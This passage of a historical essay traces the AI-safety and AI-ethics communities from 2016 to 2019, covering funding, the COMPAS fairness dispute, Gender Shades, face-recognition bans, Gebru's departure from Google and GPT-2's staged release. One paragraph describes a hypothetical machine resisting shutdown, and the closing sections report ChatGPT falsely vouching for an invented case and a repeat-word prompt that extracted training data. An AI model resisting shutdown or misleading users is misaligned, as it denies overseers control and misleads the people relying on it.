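The research agenda in *Concrete Problems* was published while its most important funder, Open Philanthropy, was looking for projects. Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, had announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority for 2016. Karnofsky (2016) then recommended *Concrete Problems* on the funder's blog as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to support, and disclosed that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisers of the organization.

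In August 2016 Open Philanthropy (2016) gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell. It hoped an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter. The grant was almost four times FLI's largest of 2015. Conn (2016) wrote in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that the centre would focus on training machines to understand what people really want, rather than rely only on their initial programming.

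Bostrom's machine that calculates decimals of pi resists shutdown because it is certain of its goal. Russell's group argued that a robot unsure of what its owner wants has a reason to accept shutdown, because the owner reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot is about to do something wrong. The argument fails if the robot becomes certain too early, or if the owner often presses the switch by mistake.

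In March 2017 Open Philanthropy made a grant more than five times as large, giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he would oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes the partnership as more important than the money. Its staff reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, a leading laboratory would have far more influence than any organisation devoted only to safety. They had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, and cited Scott Alexander's essay on the subject. OpenAI had since written, however, that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons.

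They also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, another author of *Concrete Problems*, now worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The first grants for AI risk had involved similar ties.

Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI-safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI, which had richer backers, mainly gained the endorsement of a safety-minded funder. But the grant equalled almost a quarter of the total donations the non-profit later said it had received. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy granted an eighth as much to MIRI, which did no work on making AI more capable (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

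### "Machine Bias"

In 2014 Brisha Borden, who was 18, and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, in a Florida suburb and dropped them when a woman ran after them. The summer before, Vernon Prater, who was 41, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. He had already served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. A program called COMPAS rated Borden, who is Black, a high risk for future crime and Prater, who is white, a low risk. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

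*Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), opened with this pair. COMPAS, which Northpointe sold to courts and prisons across the United States, computed its scores from 137 questions. None asked about race, though one asked whether a parent had been in jail. In some states, judges saw the scores before sentencing. One Wisconsin judge read a defendant's scores, rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in state prison.

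Two striking cases can't establish a pattern, so the reporters used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters kept the people assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted someone as a reoffender if the police arrested that person for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated everyone above 4, Northpointe's "medium" and "high" bands, as higher risk. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people, most of them Black or white:

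| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had wrongly flagged nearly half of the Black defendants and fewer than a quarter of the white defendants as higher risk. Its mistakes about white defendants were more often low scores for people who were later arrested. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, the reporters still found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

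Northpointe rejected both the analysis and the claims based on it. Its defence relied on figures like those in the table's last row. About six in ten people of either race who received a higher-risk rating went on to reoffend, so the rating meant nearly the same thing for both. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp sided with Northpointe in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend regardless of race. Lowenkamp, who worked for the administrative office of the federal courts, had also co-written a study that attributed racial differences in another risk score to something other than bias.

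### Why both sides could be right

Neither side had its sums wrong. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two standards of fairness conflict whenever one group reoffends more often than the other. The proof is one line of algebra:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The symbols stand for four proportions within a group:

- p, the prevalence or base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
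- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those rated higher risk who reoffend. Northpointe wanted this to be equal across groups.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program rates higher risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it rates low risk. ProPublica looked for equality in FPR and FNR.

A program might rate two groups of 1,000 people with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both. In the first group half the people reoffend, so p is 0.5. The program misses 35 percent of the 500 reoffenders and flags the other 325. Because reoffenders make up only 60 percent of the people it flags, it also flags about 217 of the 500 non-reoffenders, or 43 percent. In the second group p is 0.4. The program flags 260 of the 400 reoffenders and about 173 of the 600 non-reoffenders, or 29 percent. A flag is equally likely to be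 correct in both groups, but a non-reoffender is much more likely to be flagged in the first. That group has more reoffenders, so the program correctly flags more people. The number of wrong flags rises in proportion, and they fall on a smaller number of non-reoffenders.

In Broward County the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so some imbalance was unavoidable as long as the ratings meant the same for both races. Choosing a different cut-off would not have removed it. But the base rates explain only part of the gap in false positives, because COMPAS also missed a far larger share of white reoffenders than Black ones. If it had missed 28 percent of both, with the same PPV, the white false positive rate would have been about 32 percent by the formula, instead of 23.5 percent.

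At about the same time, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that a similar conflict arises for calibration. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the program makes no mistakes.

The mathematics does not determine which standard a court should use. Northpointe's measure helps a judge decide how far to trust a high score, while ProPublica's gives the chance that a defendant who will not reoffend receives one anyway. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that the effects of a score depend on its use. If a higher-risk rating always added two years to a sentence, Broward's error rates would add about five months more, on average, to the sentences of Black defendants who did not reoffend than to those of white defendants who did not. If the rating led to drug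 treatment in place of prison, a defendant wrongly rated higher-risk might welcome it.

The base rates are also open to dispute because they count arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51 and 39 percent comes from policing, and the scores courts receive will reflect it even if they are perfectly calibrated.

The dispute gave computer scientists a well-defined problem and an impossibility theorem, and a large literature followed. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness, came to think that defining the problem so neatly was also a weakness of this work. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he asks whether COMPAS would have been just if the error rates had been equal. Courts would still have been locking people up for crimes they had not committed, based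 on a calculation that Northpointe kept secret. On his account, researchers liked fairness partly because it let them set aside the institution around the program. The robot paper had similarly gained readers by setting aside superintelligence. The mathematical debate made little difference to the general public, among whom the idea that algorithms can be biased went from fringe to near-consensus within a few years.

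### Two workshops in ten days

The White House heard from both communities that summer. In May 2016, its Office of Science and Technology Policy had announced a series of public workshops on AI and a working group drawn from federal agencies. It held one of the workshops with Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 28 June. The *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) addressed how engineers could guarantee the safety of a system that keeps changing as it learns. The university gave the example of a self-driving car passing through roadworks on a rainy night. Amodei was among the speakers.

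Nine days later, on 7 July, the office co-hosted the first AI Now symposium in New York. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google organised it. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts discussed inequality, labour, ethics and health care in closed sessions during the day, then joined a public evening programme. Obama's chief economist, Jason Furman, spoke about automation and jobs. The event's full title ended with "in the Near Term", which distinguished its subject from Bostrom's. In November 2017 Crawford and Whittaker turned the symposium into a research institute at New York University, one of the first devoted to the social effects of AI.

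Ariel Conn of FLI, who watched the workshops online, noticed that many speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. They then described research on control, transparency and bias, which she thought would matter just as much for advanced systems. In a written submission, the main association of AI researchers told the White House that most of its field was sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. It also called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and suggested that government consider limiting the speed of automated decisions in some settings so that people could supervise them. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote in its submission that fear of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines could become conscious, although Bostrom's argument doesn't require consciousness.

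The results appeared on 12 October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Ed Felten, a contributor to the Montreal workshop of 2014, co-chaired the subcommittee that wrote it. The council expected general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across all intellectual tasks, to be at least decades away. It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with present risks to security, privacy and safety, and fund research on the longer-term ones. This gave AI-risk researchers part of what they wanted, and MIRI called the result "very promising", but no agency had to prepare specifically for superintelligence.

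The council was more specific about fairness. It cited "Machine Bias" as evidence that some judges were using apparently biased tools, and used an example from Moritz Hardt to explain how bias can arise without prejudice. A program that looks for false names may learn to treat unusual names as suspect, and then reject the real names of people in a small ethnic minority. The council recommended that federal agencies take extra care over the fairness of systems that make important decisions about individuals, and review the terms of their grants to states and cities that buy such systems.

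The chapter on safety quoted the five cleaning-robot problems in full, but it called on professionals and their societies to work towards a mature field of safety engineering. The council considered the two subjects technically related because in both cases engineers try to prevent behaviour they did not intend. It cited the example of Google's photo software, which had labelled some dark-skinned people as gorillas. Amodei had said on FLI's podcast that the same incident strengthened his interest in safety.

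None of the recommendations was binding, and the administration left office three months later. Neither community had yet achieved much in Washington in terms of laws or offices.

### The Partnership on AI

Meanwhile, on 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that would study the technology's effects and recommend good practice. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reports that each company would hold one of ten board seats and that academics and non-profits would fill the other five. The agenda included fairness, transparency, privacy and the reliability of the technology. The founders said they did not intend to lobby governments. Parloff thought they wanted, at least in part, to calm public fears about AI.

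Apple, absent at first, joined the Partnership on AI in January 2017. The board then added its outside members, including Amodei, Furman and Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union, so both communities were represented. According to the partnership, its first working groups, in 2018, included one on fairness and accountability and another on safety-critical AI. The outsiders could advise the companies but could not compel them to act, and the digital-rights group Access Now resigned from the partnership in 2020.

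### The Asilomar principles

FLI held its second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the California coast, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. More than 100 people came by invitation, including Musk, Bostrom, Russell and the research leaders Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook. Economists, lawyers and a few campaigners for civil liberties and against autonomous weapons also attended. The researchers who had organised the Montreal workshop and AI Now had no prominent role.

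The participants discussed a draft list of principles, and FLI kept those with at least 90 percent support. Five of the resulting 23 Asilomar principles concerned research, thirteen concerned ethics and values, and five concerned longer-term issues. They were blunter than FLI's 2015 open letter, calling for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" and for strict controls on systems that improve themselves. They also stated that superintelligence should serve all of humanity rather than one state or organisation. Leading AI researchers had accepted AI-risk language that many of their colleagues still found embarrassing, though agreement was easier because FLI had chosen the guests.

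The principles, published eight months after "Machine Bias", covered privacy, human dignity and the sharing of AI's economic benefits, but none mentioned bias or discrimination. The closest was a principle on judicial transparency, which said that any autonomous system involved in a court's decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can check. COMPAS would have struggled to meet it while Northpointe kept its calculations secret. No court or company had to follow the principles, so Broward County could keep using COMPAS scores.

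## 2018–2021: Audits, ethics principles and the break with Google

In 2018 many AI-ethics researchers worked for or received research funding from the companies whose systems they studied. This arrangement produced some of the field's most effective work. It broke down publicly in December 2020, when Google parted ways with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper about language models, the text-predicting programs behind later chatbots.

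### The first FAT* conference

The 2014 Montreal workshop grew into a full conference, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAT*), which first opened on 23 February 2018 at New York University's law school. Three weeks earlier, the conference had announced that over 450 people would attend. Solon Barocas, one of the two Montreal organisers, chaired the event, and Latanya Sweeney gave the opening lecture. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, in 2019 and became ACM FAccT after the 2020 meeting.

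The conference programme included lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. The published proceedings, PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018), contain papers on stereotypes in Bollywood films, discrimination in online advertising and software that helps a child-protection hotline screen calls. In a paper on predictive policing, Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed how a program can keep sending officers to the same district, because officers record more crime wherever they patrol. Google and Facebook helped pay for the conference, as did the MacArthur Foundation and other donors.

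### "Gender Shades"

The best-known paper of that first conference, *Gender Shades*, began when Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, struggled to get face-detection software to work on her own face. According to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a page from the Algorithmic Justice League, which she founded, this led to her master's thesis and then to the paper, which she wrote with Gebru, who was at Microsoft Research at the time.

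In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined the photographs that engineers used to test facial-analysis software. In one collection, which a US government agency had designed to be geographically diverse, nearly 80 percent of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4 percent were darker-skinned women. A high overall score can hide failures on such a small group, as Hanna Wallach had warned in Montreal.

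They therefore built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the portraits were public. A dermatologist settled each person's place on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the other three darker. They then ran the portraits through commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female. The services made these shares of errors:

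| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM's service was right less than two times in three for darker-skinned women, but a customer who saw only the last column would have thought it was right about seven times in eight. Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the test set but accounted for between 61 and 72 percent of the errors, depending on the service.

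Buolamwini and Gebru used the South African portraits to check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap. These portraits were about as sharp as the European ones and included both lighter and darker faces. The pattern stayed the same, and all of Microsoft's mistakes on them involved darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru left open whether skin colour itself confused the software or went together with face shapes and hairstyles that were rare in the companies' training photographs.

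### Did naming the companies work?

In December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies a version of the paper that didn't name them, about seven weeks before the *New York Times* reported the results and named them. IBM released a new version of its service 66 days after receiving the paper. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent at Microsoft, 4.1 percent at Face++ and 17 percent at IBM. Overall error rates fell too, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by making the service worse for everyone else. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, a small American firm, which "Gender Shades" had left out. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 31 percent at Amazon and 22.5 percent at Kairos, while neither company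 made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

We would expect this result if public naming works, but it doesn't prove that it does. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. Publicity also reached companies that the first study had not named. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reports Kairos's chief executive as saying that the research had inspired a new algorithm, released that October, after the second test. A company can also do well on a known test without doing equally well elsewhere. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured, because it counted only answers in which the software was at least 99 percent confident.

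Efforts to make face recognition fairer also raised a problem of consent, which error rates don't measure. To improve its software, IBM assembled a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to help train face recognition.

Amazon objected, correctly, that guessing a person's sex is a different task from matching a face to a police photograph. Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of face matching. Across 189 algorithms, wrong matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, though some algorithms did much better than others.

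### Bans and moratoria on face recognition

Many campaigners opposed even accurate face recognition, so better accuracy could not settle the dispute. On 14 May 2019 San Francisco banned its police and other departments from using the technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, celebrated the 8-to-1 vote. It complained that face recognition misidentified women and people of colour, but said a flawless system would also be dangerous because it could track people through a city in real time.

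Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, calls the ban the first of its kind in an American city and traces it to the false arrest of a driver, Denise Green. That arrest resulted from an error by a licence-plate reader, not facial recognition. "Gender Shades" gave the campaign for the ban strong evidence, but the campaign was about surveillance and had begun without the paper. Unlike the Asilomar principles, the resulting ban was binding.

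The companies acted a year later, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2020) recorded three announcements in one week of June. On Monday IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition. On Wednesday Amazon barred the police from using its face recognition software for a year. On Thursday Microsoft repeated that it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law. Amazon had known about its own error rates for well over a year, which suggests that the protests influenced it more than the audit did. Dastin (2021) reported in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* that the company had extended its ban until further notice.

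Local rules proved less stable. Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* counted 17 full or partial bans in 2022 and suggested that their number might already have peaked. State legislatures kept passing milder limits, and by the end of 2024 fifteen states restricted police use, according to Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025). Congress has still not passed the national law that Microsoft asked for, and EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics* lists another bill, which Senator Markey introduced in September 2026. That month, Blake (2026) found in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* that cases built on earlier face searches were still in Milwaukee's courts after its police had stopped using the technology.

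Facial recognition has become more accurate since. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups in NIST's tests. It also counts fifteen people whom police wrongly arrested after a false match. Most were Black, though the fifteenth, Robert Dillon, is white. Even a very accurate program that searches millions of faces will sometimes return the wrong person, and an officer who takes the match as proof will arrest them.

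### Project Maven

In the spring of 2018, news spread that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began by stating that Google "should not be in the business of war". Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of AI Now, was among the organisers. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. About a dozen employees resigned in protest.

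In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. Days later it published a set of AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The staff had leverage because few people could do their jobs and competitors wanted to hire them. Google could withdraw the promise whenever it wished, and did so in February 2025.

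### Eighty-four sets of principles

Many organizations published AI principles around the same time as Google. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents, nearly nine in ten of them published after 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. None came from an African or South American government or institution, so the international discussion was mostly among rich countries.

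The documents named many of the same principles but differed on why they mattered and what they required. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. Some authors wanted transparency so that customers would trust a product, and others so that a court could determine who was to blame. These aims require disclosing different information to different people. Few documents explained what to do when two principles conflict, as privacy and fairness did when IBM collected its images of faces.

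The most official version came in May 2019, when 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. Under these principles, AI should respect human rights and fairness, and be robust and safe throughout its life. People should be able to understand and challenge it, and someone should be accountable for it. A month later, the G20 governments, including China's and Russia's, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. Neither text was binding, but they gave officials a shared vocabulary that could accommodate the concerns of both research communities.

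### The charge of ethics washing

Critics noticed that companies published their principles just as governments began to discuss laws. They accused companies of ethics washing, which meant using talk of ethics to improve their image or avoid regulation without changing their conduct. One of these critics, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had served on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines of April 2019. He was assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He said the group's industry members had the phrase taken out.

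Some evidence suggested that principles alone change little. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 168 software developers and students a set of workplace ethical dilemmas and told some of them to consider the ACM's code of ethics. The answers of those told to consider the code did not differ measurably from the others'.

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise on its AI principles. More than 2,000 employees demanded the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The episode shows how little thought went into the council. Some critics objected to James, while others objected to an advisory body with no power over any product, whoever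 sat on it.

Corporate funding was a subtler worry. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) looked up the funding of computer-science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of the AI specialists whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. The Abdallas compared these companies' methods with those of the tobacco industry, which had paid for research to look responsible and to steer scientists towards convenient questions. The comparison is weaker on intent, because the Abdallas had no equivalent of the internal documents that later proved the tobacco companies' intentions. They also could not show that the money had altered any finding.

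In October 2020 the digital-rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, which five technology companies had founded in 2016. Access Now had seen no sign that membership changed how the companies behaved or made them consult civil society more regularly. It also wanted an outright ban on face recognition for mass surveillance, which a partnership that included Amazon and Microsoft was unlikely to support.

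Defenders of company ethics work had good replies. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned in 2020 against "ethics bashing," arguing that people who dismiss moral argument as public relations lose the means to say what a law should require. Principles also sometimes guided decisions. In December 2018 Google declined to sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the policy questions, giving up a market that Amazon was pursuing. "Gender Shades" was perhaps the best reply. Gebru worked for Microsoft when she helped publish the company's error rates, and Microsoft responded by fixing the product.

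### Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru moved to Google later in 2018 and ran the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In the autumn of 2020 they wrote a paper with several Google colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, on the risks of ever larger language models, a technology Google's search engine already relied on. In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

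Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff in an email that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the conference deadline, though Google required two weeks. He said the reviewers found it below standard because it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. By his account, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone it had consulted, and wrote that she would otherwise work out a leaving date. He said Google could not agree to the conditions and accepted her resignation.

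Gebru says that Google fired her. She had offered to take her name off the paper if managers explained who had objected and why. If they refused, she would discuss a last day after her holiday. On 2 December, while still on holiday, she learned that Google had ended her employment immediately. Google cited an email in which she had told colleagues that the company silenced people like her and that its diversity work was pointless. Both sides agree that she set conditions and raised the possibility of leaving, but they disagree about whether that amounted to resigning. Google's decision to end her employment immediately, with the email as an additional reason, is hard to reconcile with a simple resignation.

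Her colleagues also disputed the two-week rule, saying that Google often approved papers at a day's notice and normally checked them for trade secrets, not for omitted research. Later that month Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" and had asked researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one paper. About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 other people signed a protest. Pichai apologised that her departure had made some employees doubt their place at the company, but he did not apologise for the departure itself.

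Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, which are compatible with Google's account, she had used a program to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

Google was a sponsor of FAccT, which was due to meet two weeks later, and the organisers suspended the sponsorship. The argument about funding continued at the conference after Google was no longer a sponsor. In 2022 Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft presented a paper there that compared FAccT with medicine, where researchers had learned to distrust studies funded by manufacturers. FAccT now has a sponsorship policy, and its organisers published funding disclosures for the 2022 and 2023 meetings.

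Gebru chose to leave corporate research. On 2 December 2021, a year to the day after losing her job, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from the MacArthur and Ford foundations and others, about two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy had given Stuart Russell's AI-risk centre at Berkeley. The funding made DAIR independent of technology companies but could not pay for training the largest models.

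### What "Stochastic Parrots" got right and wrong

In the disputed paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which appeared at FAccT in March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. The largest had grown from 340 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, to 1.6 trillion in about two years. Mitchell signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In her slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) also credits three colleagues who are missing from the byline: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

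The paper first discusses carbon emissions. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that developing one translation model had released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They asked whether people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, should bear the environmental harm from English models when nobody was building models in their language, Dhivehi. Dean had a point here. In 2021 he and other researchers at Google and Berkeley calculated that the real figure for the translation model was 3.2 tonnes, because Google had run the search on small models and efficient chips. Google had not published enough for outsiders to know this. The same researchers put the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about 552 tonnes. The 284-tonne estimate was therefore nearly ninety times too high for the translation model, but the largest models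 had already exceeded it. Bender and colleagues also expected that using models might eventually consume more energy than training them, and Google reported in 2022 that this was true of its own models.

Bender and colleagues objected that a huge collection of web pages need not be diverse, and their objection has held up. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-2 on pages linked from the forum Reddit, where two-thirds of American users were men. Some developers then removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex, which also removed pages that gay and transgender people had written about their own lives. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document. Leading companies did the opposite, and OpenAI disclosed nothing about the make-up of GPT-4's training data in its 2023 report on the model. Later training made models much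 politer without removing the underlying bias. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that models that spoke well of Black people when asked directly still assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, harsher sentences.

Later models have undermined the argument by Bender and colleagues that a language model cannot learn meaning because it sees only the form of language, never what the words refer to. They held that researchers who chased higher test scores with bigger models were being led "down the garden path". They had evidence from the model BERT, which in 2019 came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments, then fell to the level of guessing once researchers added mirror-image questions so that giveaway words such as "not" appeared equally often with right and wrong answers. But larger models went further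 than they expected, writing long working programs and mathematical proofs that a computer can check, which nobody can do by exploiting giveaway words.

There is also evidence against the claim that such systems have no model of the world. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model's next moves fitted the altered board. Developers now also train models on images and by rewarding correct answers, so "only form" no longer describes the training either. Philosophers can still dispute whether any of this counts as "understanding", but the argument was wrong about what bigger models would be able to do.

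Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it was "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" based on how likely those forms were to occur together. Members of the American Dialect Society voted the phrase the AI-related word of the year for 2023.

Bender and colleagues' last argument was that people who read fluent text assume somebody meant it and will answer for it, however capable the model that produced it. Their example was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The error was hard to spot because the translation read like something a person might write. They also predicted that people would use models to produce term papers and extremist propaganda in bulk, and that users would extract private information from the training data. Students and propagandists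 soon began using models this way, and in 2023 researchers recovered names and contact details from ChatGPT by telling it to repeat a single word forever. In June of that year, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was.

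## 2018–2022: AI-risk researchers build companies and institutions

OpenAI, whose founders had warned that advanced AI could do immense damage, developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of the language models that Bender, Gebru and colleagues discussed in "Stochastic Parrots". Dario Amodei, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, led the teams that built them. Between 2018 and 2022, he and other AI-risk researchers helped create the leading models, and their community acquired its own training programmes, laboratories and donors.

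### OpenAI's Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter for its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If another project that shared its values and concern for safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

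The promise addressed Nick Bostrom's worry about a race, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival's values were good enough. OpenAI left the promise out of the principles it published in April 2026, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

OpenAI also used the Charter to explain why people who feared AGI should build it. It argued that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affected society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It expected to publish less of its research for safety and security reasons.

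### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI acted on that expectation ten months later. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Amodei and his colleagues presented GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could continue almost any opening with a page of coherent prose, but even on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a version less than a tenth the size.

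The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued for openness and recalled press reports that AI research was becoming "too dangerous to release". In the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to produce. The EFF thought the dangers deserved a debate but criticised OpenAI for hinting at them without backing them up. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

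OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, while outside researchers tested each one. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the one with 774 million scored 6.72 and the full model scored 6.91. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Other researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

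OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, a rate it considered too low for the detector to be used alone. If a detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of text, and 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written, it will correctly flag 95 articles but also flag 495 written by people, so about five out of six flags will be wrong.

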